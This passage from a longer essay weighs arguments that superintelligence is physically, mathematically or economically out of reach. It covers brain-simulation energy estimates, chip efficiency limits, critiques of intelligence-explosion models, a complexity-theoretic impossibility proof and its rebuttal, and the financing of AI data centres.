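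He argues that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to physically optimal because it combines the simplest ways of processing nearby information and bringing in distant information. That may be true of how efficiently it moves data, but it doesn't show that developers train transformers in the best way or on the best data. In January 2026 his own team released a method for training coding agents that beat the previous best open-source method and cost $500 to run. He could fairly answer that the method mainly helps small models catch up with larger ones by imitating them, and doesn't improve on the best models.

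### The power needed to simulate a brain

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a more dramatic conclusion from a different starting point. They use figures from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts, and one second of brain activity took more than eight hours, about 30,000 times slower than nature. They scale this up as follows:

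- A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, so it would need 2.7 megawatts.
- A human brain has a thousand times as many again, which brings the total to 2.7 gigawatts.
- To run in real time, the simulation would have to be 30,000 times faster and would need about 81 terawatts.
- A superintelligence should exceed people by at least as much as people exceed chimpanzees, whose brains are a third the size. Multiplying by three gives about 240 terawatts.
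- If it has to outperform all of humanity together, multiplying by 8 billion gives about 2 × 10^24 watts, or half a percent of the Sun's output.

Their published totals, 9.7 × 10^14 and 7.8 × 10^24 watts, are four times higher. They say the brain is 9 × 10^8 times more efficient than the simulation before correcting for speed, but 2.7 gigawatts divided by the 12 watts they assume for a brain is 2.25 × 10^8. The error makes little difference to their argument, because even the corrected figure for surpassing one person is 200 times the roughly 1.2 terawatts that American power stations can generate.

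The main problem with Stiefel and Coggan's estimate of 81 terawatts is that it takes a detailed simulation as the standard. Simulating every electron in a pocket calculator would also use an enormous amount of power, even though addition itself needs very little. *AHaH Computing* (2014) makes a similar extrapolation from an IBM simulation with much simpler neurons and gets just over 7 gigawatts for a human-scale cortex in real time, about 10,000 times less. Both figures depend mainly on how much biological detail the programmers chose to include.

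The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar argument in 2015. He estimated that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that matching the brain's efficiency would take 40 doublings of three years each, or 120 years. Sandberg replied that efficiency was doubling every 1.57 years. The chips in the table above took about 2.9 years per doubling, which is closer to Krauss's figure than to Sandberg's.

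But Sandberg's main objection, which doesn't depend on the trend, is that a designed AI need not copy neurons at all. One standard model of a neuron takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond, while a simplified model that behaves similarly takes 13. Special-purpose hardware can save another factor of 10 to 100. The largest savings may come from doing a task without simulating neurons. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person an hour and a computer microseconds, because the computer doesn't have to represent each item through the activity of many neurons.

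Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine needn't reproduce the brain's structure, but they insist that it must do the same amount of computation. They think clever code is too inflexible to replace that computation. They say that leaving out biological detail could save a factor of a thousand but would not solve the problem. Yet that saving would cut the power needed to surpass only one person from 240 terawatts to 240 gigawatts, a fifth of American generating capacity. A large country could physically supply that much, though it would be extremely expensive. Matching tens of thousands of experts, as the DeepMind definition requires, would still be out of reach on these figures.

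Later developments support Sandberg. The AI systems that have written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts don't simulate biological neurons, and they run in ordinary data centres. Stiefel and Coggan would say that mathematics is a limited domain, as they said of text and chess. Sandberg admits that nobody can say how much computation intelligence needs until someone understands intelligence. His reply rebuts their argument that the energy requirement must be impossible to meet, but it doesn't show that the requirement will be small.

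In a 2015 version of his argument, Dettmers estimated that running the brain's algorithms takes at least 10^21 FLOP/s, and concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. Byrnes (2021) disputes this estimate in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*. The estimate multiplies the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by the number of branches on each neuron, as if every synapse interacted separately with every branch. Byrnes thinks a program could process the synapses first and then combine their effects branch by branch, which means adding the two numbers instead of multiplying them. The program could also keep a running record of each neuron's state rather than compare many past moments, and skip silent synapses.

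These changes cut the figure by a factor of about 50,000. Byrnes stresses that he is objecting to one estimate, not offering his own. He doesn't address the hardware limits, and the 2025 essay doesn't use the 10^21 figure, so his criticism does little to weaken that essay.

### How far chips are from the physical limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computation. The Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) calculates it as 2.87 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A B200 that draws 1,000 watts and does 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second uses 4.4 × 10^-13 joules per operation, about 150 million times the limit for a single bit.

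But an operation erases more than one bit. By Takahashi's rule, arithmetic on N-bit numbers erases between N and N log N bits, which is 16 to 64 bits for 16-bit numbers. The theoretical minimum energy is then roughly 5 × 10^-20 to 2 × 10^-19 joules per operation. The B200 uses about 2 to 10 million times that much. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.9 years, chips would take about 60 years to reach the minimum.

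They will almost certainly stop well before that, for reasons that have to do with reliability and distance.

Heat in a chip can flip a stored bit by accident. The chance of this depends on the energy barrier that holds the bit in place, and is about one in two if the barrier is no higher than the Landauer limit. A B200 has 208 billion transistors. If each switched 2 billion times a second, keeping errors to about one an hour would require a barrier around 80 times the limit. Engineers can tolerate less reliable parts by adding spare bits and checking them, but the checking also takes energy. In the figures Takahashi cites, real transistors used about 10^-17 joules per switch, or 3,500 times the limit.

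Sending one bit along a millimetre of on-chip wire takes roughly 0.06 picojoules at normal voltages, about 20 million times the Landauer limit. Moving a 16-bit number a few millimetres can therefore take more energy than multiplying it. Better transistors hardly change this, because the energy depends on the wire and the voltage. Lowering the voltage would reduce this energy, but it also makes circuits slower and more prone to error.

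**Memory.** Reading one bit from the stacked memory beside a modern GPU takes around 4 picojoules. Reading a 16-bit number therefore takes about 64 picojoules, the same energy a B200 uses for 150 operations.

Reversible computers could in principle avoid the limit. It applies to erasing information, and they don't have to erase any because they can run every step backwards. But Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that such a machine can seem to use almost no energy because nobody has counted the energy needed to supply it with blank memory. Stiefel and Coggan also doubt that reversible computing could run fast enough.

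A more practical floor on energy use still leaves some room for improvement. The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* assumes that energy will never cost less than about one euro per 10^22 operations. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a B200 uses about 120 euros' worth of electricity to perform that many operations, so even this pessimistic assumption allows a hundredfold improvement. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that brains are already close to the practical limit for conventional computing. If so, machines may never be much more efficient than brains, but a machine that matched them could run a human-level mind on about 20 watts.

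### The forecast after a year

Dettmers has predicted an imminent end to progress before. In a forum comment from about 2020, he wrote that chips would reach hard physical limits "within a couple of years" and that only two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic. If training computation has kept growing fourfold a year, it has increased about 4,000-fold since then, well beyond his factor of 100, although he allowed another factor of 10 to 100 for models that spread more easily across many chips. He also warned that adding GPUs to a large cluster sometimes slowed training, but developers have since found ways to train on far larger clusters.

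Dettmers predicted in 2025 that scaling had one or two years left, and the first of those years has just passed. Nvidia announced its next GPU, Rubin, in January 2026. By the company's figures, it reads memory at 22 trillion bytes a second, 2.75 times as fast as the B200, and trains with 4-bit numbers 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation. It also draws more power, so the gain per watt is smaller. Dettmers had allowed for faster memory, but Rubin counts against his claim that the last generation of significant GPU improvements was essentially over.

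Chips can also get cheaper without getting better. Nvidia's gross margin has been above 70% in recent years, so strong competition could cut prices a lot. In October 2026, the industry analysts at SemiAnalysis (2026) judged that Amazon's Trainium chips, previously suited mainly to inference, had become good for training too. They also counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction. Scaling was evidently still physically feasible, though building this much fits Dettmers's view that further progress will take exponentially more money.

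He was wrong to suggest, in late 2025, that Google's Gemini might be a sign of a plateau in the models themselves. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says that opinion reversed as he was finishing research on why people had become more pessimistic about AI progress. Opinion is weak evidence, but the evaluation group METR also calculated that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The longer version of his forecast runs until December 2027 and would need a sharp slowdown in the coming year.

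## The case that difficulty and bottlenecks will stop it

Even with enough chips, AI might run into difficulties and bottlenecks. Some critics go further and call superintelligence incoherent or mathematically impossible. The best of these arguments are about how fast AI can improve or how much it could do in the world, but people often misread them as arguments that AI will stop near human level.

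### Growth that doesn't last

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the prediction that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond people. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may get close to the human level, but he doubts that accelerating growth could last.

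In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad first argues that a claim like this needs extraordinary evidence, because explosive growth usually ends. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in November 2026. That date has passed, and the world's population is a little over 8 billion.

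Research also tends to get harder as it goes on. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. Chip design and drug research both show this pattern, and he argues that AI researchers will face it too, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a project has ten stages of equal length, and AI does nine of them instantly. The project is still only ten times faster, because the remaining stage takes as long as before. That stage might be mining a key material or building a power station. Finite resources and physical laws, such as those that limit chips, can slow progress further.

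Thorstad's last reason is that more computing power brings surprisingly little improvement. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computation led to only linear improvements in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

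Chalmers, one of the philosophers who defend rapid growth, supports his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their abilities differed by a fairly small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when many easy ideas were still undiscovered. He also says Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at designing machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

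His dispute with Bostrom is about an equation. Bostrom says that the rate at which a system's intelligence increases equals the effort put into improving it, weighted by quality, divided by its recalcitrance. Suppose the system does all the work itself, so that effort is proportional to its own intelligence, I, and suppose the first doubling takes a year. Everything then depends on what happens to recalcitrance:

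| Recalcitrance | How intelligence grows | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Towards infinity within two years | Just under 2 years |
| Stays constant | Exponentially | About 10 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | By the same amount every year | 999 years |

Bostrom argues from Moore's law that improving a system can get easier as it improves. If computers doubled in capacity every 18 months while designers' efforts stayed roughly constant, each equal gain in capacity must have taken less effort than the last. Thorstad answers that capacity isn't intelligence, and that chipmakers kept up the pace only by putting in far more research effort. Bostrom's other suggested sources of rapid improvement include simplifying a brain emulation once it works, letting a system read the Library of Congress, and a single clever insight into software. Thorstad finds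 the first two plausible but too small to matter, and says the third just restates the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

These objections count heavily against the 18-month explosion but much less against superintelligence itself. A machine that improves by the same amount every year will eventually pass any fixed level, and Thorstad says his reasons don't make even an explosion physically impossible. If he is right, superintelligence may take longer and cost more.

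Whether growth in intelligence is "linear" also depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess ratings, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains 1,200 points against a fixed opponent goes from even odds to about a thousand to one. Growth that is linear in rating points is therefore exponential in odds, and neither scale is obviously the true measure of intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it is an equal problem for Chalmers, whose "10 percent more intelligent" has no agreed unit either.

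Finally, the number of researchers can increase. If developers can run twenty times as many artificial researchers at short notice, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, total discoveries may increase even as each one gets harder to make. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho judge it quite plausible that AIs will far surpass today's experts once they automate AI research, or at least that the bottlenecks "don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent this". This cautious judgement covers only one period of growth, and Thorstad could accept it without accepting the growth predicted to follow.

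### Is there one thing called intelligence?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He saw intelligence as a mixture of many abilities that differs from mind to mind. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do. Kelly expected many kinds of artificial mind, each better than us at some things and worse at others. He also saw no reason to think any of these abilities could increase without limit, since nothing else we know of in nature does.

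The usual answer is that superintelligence doesn't require intelligence to be measured on a single scale. Bostrom's definition compares a machine with the best human brains field by field. If the machine is better at mathematics, medicine, law and persuasion, nobody has to combine these into one number to see that it surpasses people. It also needs only more ability than people have, not unlimited ability.

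Kelly's point is a stronger objection to claims about growth rates. A system that improves in some fields and not in others doesn't have a single rate of improvement, so the smooth curves in the last few pages may not describe anything real.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they compare machines with people who use technology rather than with unaided brains.

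They also doubt that many real tasks allow machines to outperform people by as much as they do in chess. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If an election is close to a coin toss, no forecaster, however intelligent, can call it correctly much more than half the time.

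This is a good objection to the definition of superintelligence, because a system can't far exceed human performance on a task where people are already near the best possible score. But it would rule out superintelligence only if it applied to a great many tasks, and there is clearly room to improve at curing cancer or proving theorems. The comparison with well-equipped people also has a limit. In chess, a person who overrules a modern program nearly always makes it play worse, so the program now plays best by itself.

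Narayanan and Kapoor expect useful AI to spread slowly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes them as saying that use lags decades behind innovation where safety matters. Their example is a tool made by the medical software company Epic to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Such slow adoption could badly delay the income that developers need, but a system can be superintelligent whether or not hospitals use it.

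### A proof that AGI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present a mathematical proof that nobody can build human-like AI by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They accept that the mind is a kind of computation and that a program for it exists. Their claim is that engineers can't find it.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She has perfect data, with as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some maximum length, that picks behaviour a human might show in a given situation. The program only has to beat random choice by at least 1/n^d, where n is the length of the situation's description and d is a fixed number. If n is 1,000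 and d is 2, an advantage of one in a million is enough. She also needs only a similarly modest chance of finding such a program.

The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Take a set of data with a promise attached. Either a short, fast program predicts it perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss.
2. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.
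3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples.
4. If the program beat chance, the data would be predictable. If it repeatedly failed, the data would almost certainly not be. That would solve an NP-hard problem quickly, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely, and that seemingly human-like systems are "decoys" that would fail rigorous tests.

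Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof doesn't match the story. Ingenia learns from human behaviour in the story, but the proof requires her method to work on any data that a computer can generate quickly, including data designed to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is very different from such data. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. So the proof establishes only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known for decades.

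He shows how much this matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The same proof would then show that no computer can learn to sort the photographs, but a neural network did so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions make the problem easier than it is in reality, so real engineers must do worse than their hypothetical engineer, Ingenia. But Guerzhoy points out that requiring her to cope with any data also makes the problem harder. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically, allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human data, and show that the hard parts of human behaviour are ones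 we care about. Predicting messages that a person enciphers with a secret random key can't be learned, for example, but no one would say that an AI lacked intelligence for failing at it.

Even a correct version of the theorem would have limited relevance here, because it concerns imitation of people, and a superintelligence could be very unlike a person. AlphaZero, for instance, learned chess without studying any human games.

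In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. The refutation doesn't affect the theorem, which needs only the assumption that no method, including those that use random numbers, solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size. The assumption is closely tied to whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post from before the refutation, says there isn't even a viable approach to settling it.

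The refutation does weaken the claim that learning must use an "astronomical" amount of resources. For a problem of size 1,000, a method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^301 steps, while one that takes 2^√n needs about 3 billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Neither method is polynomial, so both are "intractable" in the technical sense. Ingenia's problem may still be hard, because translating it into 3-SAT could make it vastly larger. But NP-hardness alone no longer gives much reason to think that solving it takes astronomical resources at any particular size.

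### Factories, ships and barnacles

The programmer George Hotz believed in runaway self-improvement until he founded a hardware company. Writing as geohot (2026) in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, he complains that people who write about superintelligence have never had to deal with a supplier who sends the wrong part, or a device that randomly fails after 20 minutes. He responds to a picture of a data centre floating in the ocean by asking, "Did you consider the barnacles?" Delays usually have causes other than human slowness. A ship from China takes three weeks whoever ordered the goods, and a chip takes three months to make in a factory where people do very little.

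The three months a factory takes to make a new chip would limit progress, though perhaps less than it sounds. An AI that designed each chip instantly, but had to wait for it to be made before designing the next, could still produce ten generations in two and a half years. It would wait far longer if each generation needed a new kind of factory. Software improvements don't have to wait for a factory, although testing them takes computing time.

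Denain and Ho think this debate is missing half of its evidence, because researchers have studied how capable AI might become but have hardly asked how difficult particular inventions are. A nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, but predictions that AI will produce molecular machines or near-light-speed spacecraft within a couple of years rarely include an estimate of the work involved. Denain and Ho propose choosing one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then calculating the time and materials needed.

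This kind of engineering on paper has sometimes worked. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space and that gunpowder couldn't, 41 years before any rocket got there. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples. They know of only one recent study that makes explicit assumptions about AI, in which Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robots. He found that it could double in size within weeks, so a serious look at the physical world doesn't always lead to a forecast of slow progress.

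Most of these obstacles would limit what a superintelligence could do rather than prevent one from existing. Needing five years to test a drug, for example, doesn't make a system less intelligent. Hotz himself thinks machines, or some hybrid, will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

The two questions overlap in one place. Under the DeepMind definition, a machine has only about one year to outdo what experts do in ten. No machine could find a drug and prove it safe over five years in that time, because the trial alone takes too long. That is a poor reason to conclude that superintelligence is impossible, so the test makes sense only for problems that thinking can solve or where experiments can go faster.

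### Machines larger than people

Some arguments against superintelligence would also prove things that are obviously false. On 1 April 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, gave seven reasons why no machine could ever be larger than a human. Among them:

- Biologists don't fully understand how an embryo grows into an adult, so engineers can't build anything larger than an adult.
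- "Human-level largeness" could mean height, weight, volume or something else, so any machine will be larger than people in some ways and smaller in others.
- People can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders, so there is no limit to human size for a machine to exceed.
- A human and a machine together are always larger than the machine alone.

The joke provides an easy way to check an argument. If replacing "intelligent" with "large" turns the argument into a proof that cranes are impossible, something is wrong with its reasoning. Kevin Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless fails this test, because size also has several dimensions and an oil tanker is larger than a person in all of them. The idea that people with tools will always keep ahead of machines fails too, at least as an argument that machines smarter than humans can't exist.

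Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping recent case against AGI in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They add that the world is "non-ergodic", which roughly means that past averages are an unreliable guide to the future. But a machine could do a person's work without modelling that person, just as a crane can lift loads without a model of the human body. People also manage in an unpredictable world without a complete mathematical description of it, so the lack of one can't by itself prevent intelligence.

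Thorstad's and Hotz's arguments hold up well under the same test. Large machines do get harder to build as they grow, and ports and canals do limit the size of ships. Applied to tankers, the arguments imply that growth will be slow and expensive, which is true, but not that tankers can't exist.

A satire can expose bad reasoning without showing that the conclusion is false. There might still be a ceiling on intelligence for a reason nobody has found, and whether it lies near the human level is partly an empirical question.

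### Is there a ceiling near human level?

AI has already surpassed the best human experts on many mathematical problems, which should be difficult if there were such a ceiling. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In November, work with AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

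The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October give a better idea of how often this happens. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore made no progress on roughly nine out of ten, though a human mathematician who made progress on 372 research problems in a lifetime would be extraordinary.

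Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising test scores prove little, because the answers may have leaked into the training data and developers tailor their models to the tests. That is a reasonable complaint about many benchmarks, but it doesn't apply to a conjecture that had been open for eighty years, because the training data didn't contain its answer.

Models look much less impressive on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

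The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so its scores probably understate AI's reliability on ordinary easy questions. But even a system that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a twenty-step job without a mistake only 54% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its errors.

People answer these questions easily, so better performance is clearly possible, and the results don't look like a ceiling near the human level. But they show that today's best systems aren't superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, since they beat experts in some fields and fail at some tasks that most adults can do. Kevin Kelly's picture of uneven minds describes the AI of 2026 quite well, though the unevenness may not be permanent.

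Work outside mathematics may be a more serious obstacle than picture puzzles. Wiblin says models still struggle with complex tasks in the real world. Researchers have tried to measure the problem with simulated vending machines, AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and a real shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the nature of the gap between tidy and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

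The slowness of the physical world could affect how capable AI becomes, as well as what it does afterwards. A computer can check a million attempted proofs overnight and let a model learn from every one, but it may take months to find out whether a café manager made good decisions.

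## The case that it could be built but would not pay

Some people who accept that superintelligence is technically possible doubt that its builders would get their money back. They see money and electricity as the obstacles. Developers need ever larger clusters of chips, the chips lose most of their value within a few years, and customers may not pay enough in that time to cover the cost. Lenders could then stop lending before the machines became good enough to justify the loans.

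The venture capitalist David Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that nothing short of AGI would justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade.

### Spending ahead of revenue

Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, conceded part of this case in August 2026 at a summit in Berkeley. AI revenues "don't sustain the capital expenditures we're making so far", he said, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. The investment is a bet on recursive self-improvement, which he called a "key part of the investment thesis", The Information reported. He thinks the bet is good because the beginnings of self-improvement already exist and steam engines helped to build better steam engines.

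He also warned of an "AI air pocket", in which companies spend heavily but the revenue doesn't arrive on schedule and markets react. Late revenue would be very different from no revenue. If revenue came three years late, indebted companies might go bankrupt, but whoever bought their data centres cheaply could do well. His admission about revenue deserves more weight than his optimism about self-improvement, because his employer has an interest in making the spending look justified.

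Fortune (2025) reported a Bank of America estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would spend about $399 billion on AI in 2025. Lightsource (2026), a software company that checked Sekhon's claims after the talk, puts their total capital spending for 2026 at $775 to $800 billion. At that rate, the five companies would spend as much as the whole Apollo programme cost, about $309 billion in today's money, roughly every five months. Not all of this spending is for AI. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites an estimate of $750 billion from the credit-rating company Fitch, with three quarters of it for AI.

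The American economy has financed larger investment booms relative to GDP. Marcuard Family Office gives a forecast that these companies' capital spending will reach about 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, twice the telecom boom's peak of 1.2% in 2000 but far below the 6.6% of the 2005 housing boom.

Nvidia's sales are weak evidence that AI pays, although they are often taken as proof, because they are costs to its customers. In August 2026 Nvidia reported $89 billion of data-centre revenue for a single quarter, according to Lightsource. That figure shows how much its customers spent but gives little indication of what they earned.

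The spending is starting to strain the buyers' finances. Alphabet spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was negative for the first time, at -$5.9 billion. Its cloud revenue that quarter was 82% higher than a year earlier, so the spending was bringing in customers, but not fast enough to cover the cost.

### A $900 billion cluster

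In October 2026, Adrian Cox of the Deutsche Bank Research Institute published *AI boom or doom*, which includes an estimate of the hardware needed to train an AGI. 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), a Chinese summary, gives the main steps, and simple division fills in the rest:

1. Training is assumed to take 10^30 FLOP.
2. The developer allows four months, or about 10.5 million seconds, so the cluster has to do 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s.
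3. This takes about 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which works out at 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s each, a bit over a third of their top speed with 4-bit numbers.
4. The cluster needs 26 gigawatts of power, and the hardware costs about $900 billion, or $115,000 per chip.

The $900 billion is the price of the whole cluster, which its owner can use for something else after the four-month training run. If the hardware lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, four months of it costs about $79 billion. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds roughly $8 billion, for a total of about $87 billion. Deutsche Bank's own forecast for 2030 has a similar ratio, with $200 billion of hardware and about $20 billion for a run.

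For the cost to fall from $900 billion to $200 billion, computation per dollar would have to improve about 1.5-fold a year, as it has for the past six decades. Better algorithms could lower the cost much further. If they keep tripling effective compute each year, a model that takes 10^30 operations to train with today's methods would take about 1.2 × 10^28 in 2030.

If the cluster used only 20% of its chips' arithmetic capacity, as Dan Fu says leading training runs do, it would need nearly twice as many chips and cost over $1.5 trillion. The starting figure of 10^30 is a guess, since nobody knows how much training AGI would take, let alone superintelligence.

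Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that on current trends the leading training clusters will cost over $100 billion by 2030 and support training runs of about 10^29 FLOP. That is a tenth of the computation in Deutsche Bank's forecast for at least half the money, so the two forecasts differ in the price of computation as well as the amount. Part of the difference may be that Deutsche Bank seems to assume 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

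The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. The cost of the leading system had been doubling every year. If it kept doubling, it would reach $200 billion in early 2030, about when Deutsche Bank expects that sum to buy a cluster big enough for AGI. That would only continue the existing trend, but investors would have to keep doubling their spending on the leading system every year until then.

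### What $1 trillion of equipment has to earn

On the estimates above, the five companies' AI spending in 2025 and 2026 comes to a little under $1 trillion. Suppose they bought $1 trillion of equipment all at once, it is worthless after five years, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The equipment must then earn a fixed amount each year, A, given by

A = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the price, r is the cost of capital and n is the life in years. With these numbers, A is $264 billion. In the first year, $100 billion of that is the investors' return and $164 billion repays what they put in. Over five years the payments total $1.32 trillion.

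All of this has to be left over after wages, electricity and other running costs. The answer also depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Cost of capital | Equipment lasts 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $367 billion a year | $231 billion | $155 billion |
| 10% | $402 billion | $264 billion | $187 billion |
| 20% | $475 billion | $334 billion | $261 billion |

Shortening the equipment's life from five years to three makes it harder to pay off than doubling the cost of capital does. Oddly, if Dettmers is right that chips have nearly stopped improving, today's chips will stay competitive for longer and be easier to pay off. There is some evidence that chips are holding their value. *生存还是毁灭？*, another summary of the Deutsche Bank report, by 张, reports that the price of renting a GPU for a year has risen by about a third in twelve months. But that increase reflects a temporary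 shortage.

Deutsche Bank expects AI revenue outside China to exceed $200 billion in 2026, up from less than $1 billion in 2022. If running costs take 30% of revenue, the $1 trillion of equipment needs revenue of about $377 billion, so present revenue falls well short. The gap may be wider still, because this total can count the same money twice, for example when a company pays OpenAI for a model and OpenAI pays Microsoft to run it. But if revenue keeps growing at close to its recent rate, it would close the gap within a year or two.

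The leading developers' financial accounts would help here. In 2025 Cahn put OpenAI's revenue at over $12 billion a year and Anthropic's at over $5 billion, but both companies have since grown so much that these figures are no longer a guide. Cox (2026), in *AI IPOs 101*, expected their planned share listings to bring much more transparency, as well as new money.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks the leading developers already make large profits on what they sell. He estimates that a megawatt of computing costs $10 to $15 million and that Anthropic takes in about $50 million from it, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. The estimate probably covers only the chips that serve customers. Patel expects Anthropic to have over 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which at $50 million per megawatt would bring in more than $250 billion a year, exceeding Deutsche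 Bank's figure for the whole industry outside China. He says developers are putting a growing share of their computing into research on the next model, which earns nothing yet, so a company can make a large profit on every answer it sells and still lose money overall.

The $1 trillion is also a recurring expense if the equipment has to be replaced every five years. An industry that buys $1 trillion of equipment every year will eventually have five years' worth in use, and would then need to earn $1.32 trillion a year after running costs. Nvidia's finance chief has cited forecasts of $1.3 trillion in spending for 2027 alone, although Deutsche Bank expects the five companies' annual spending to pass $1 trillion only around 2030.

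### Waiting for electricity

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Deutsche Bank's 26-gigawatt cluster would use about $23 billion of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while its hardware would cost $237 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by 9%.

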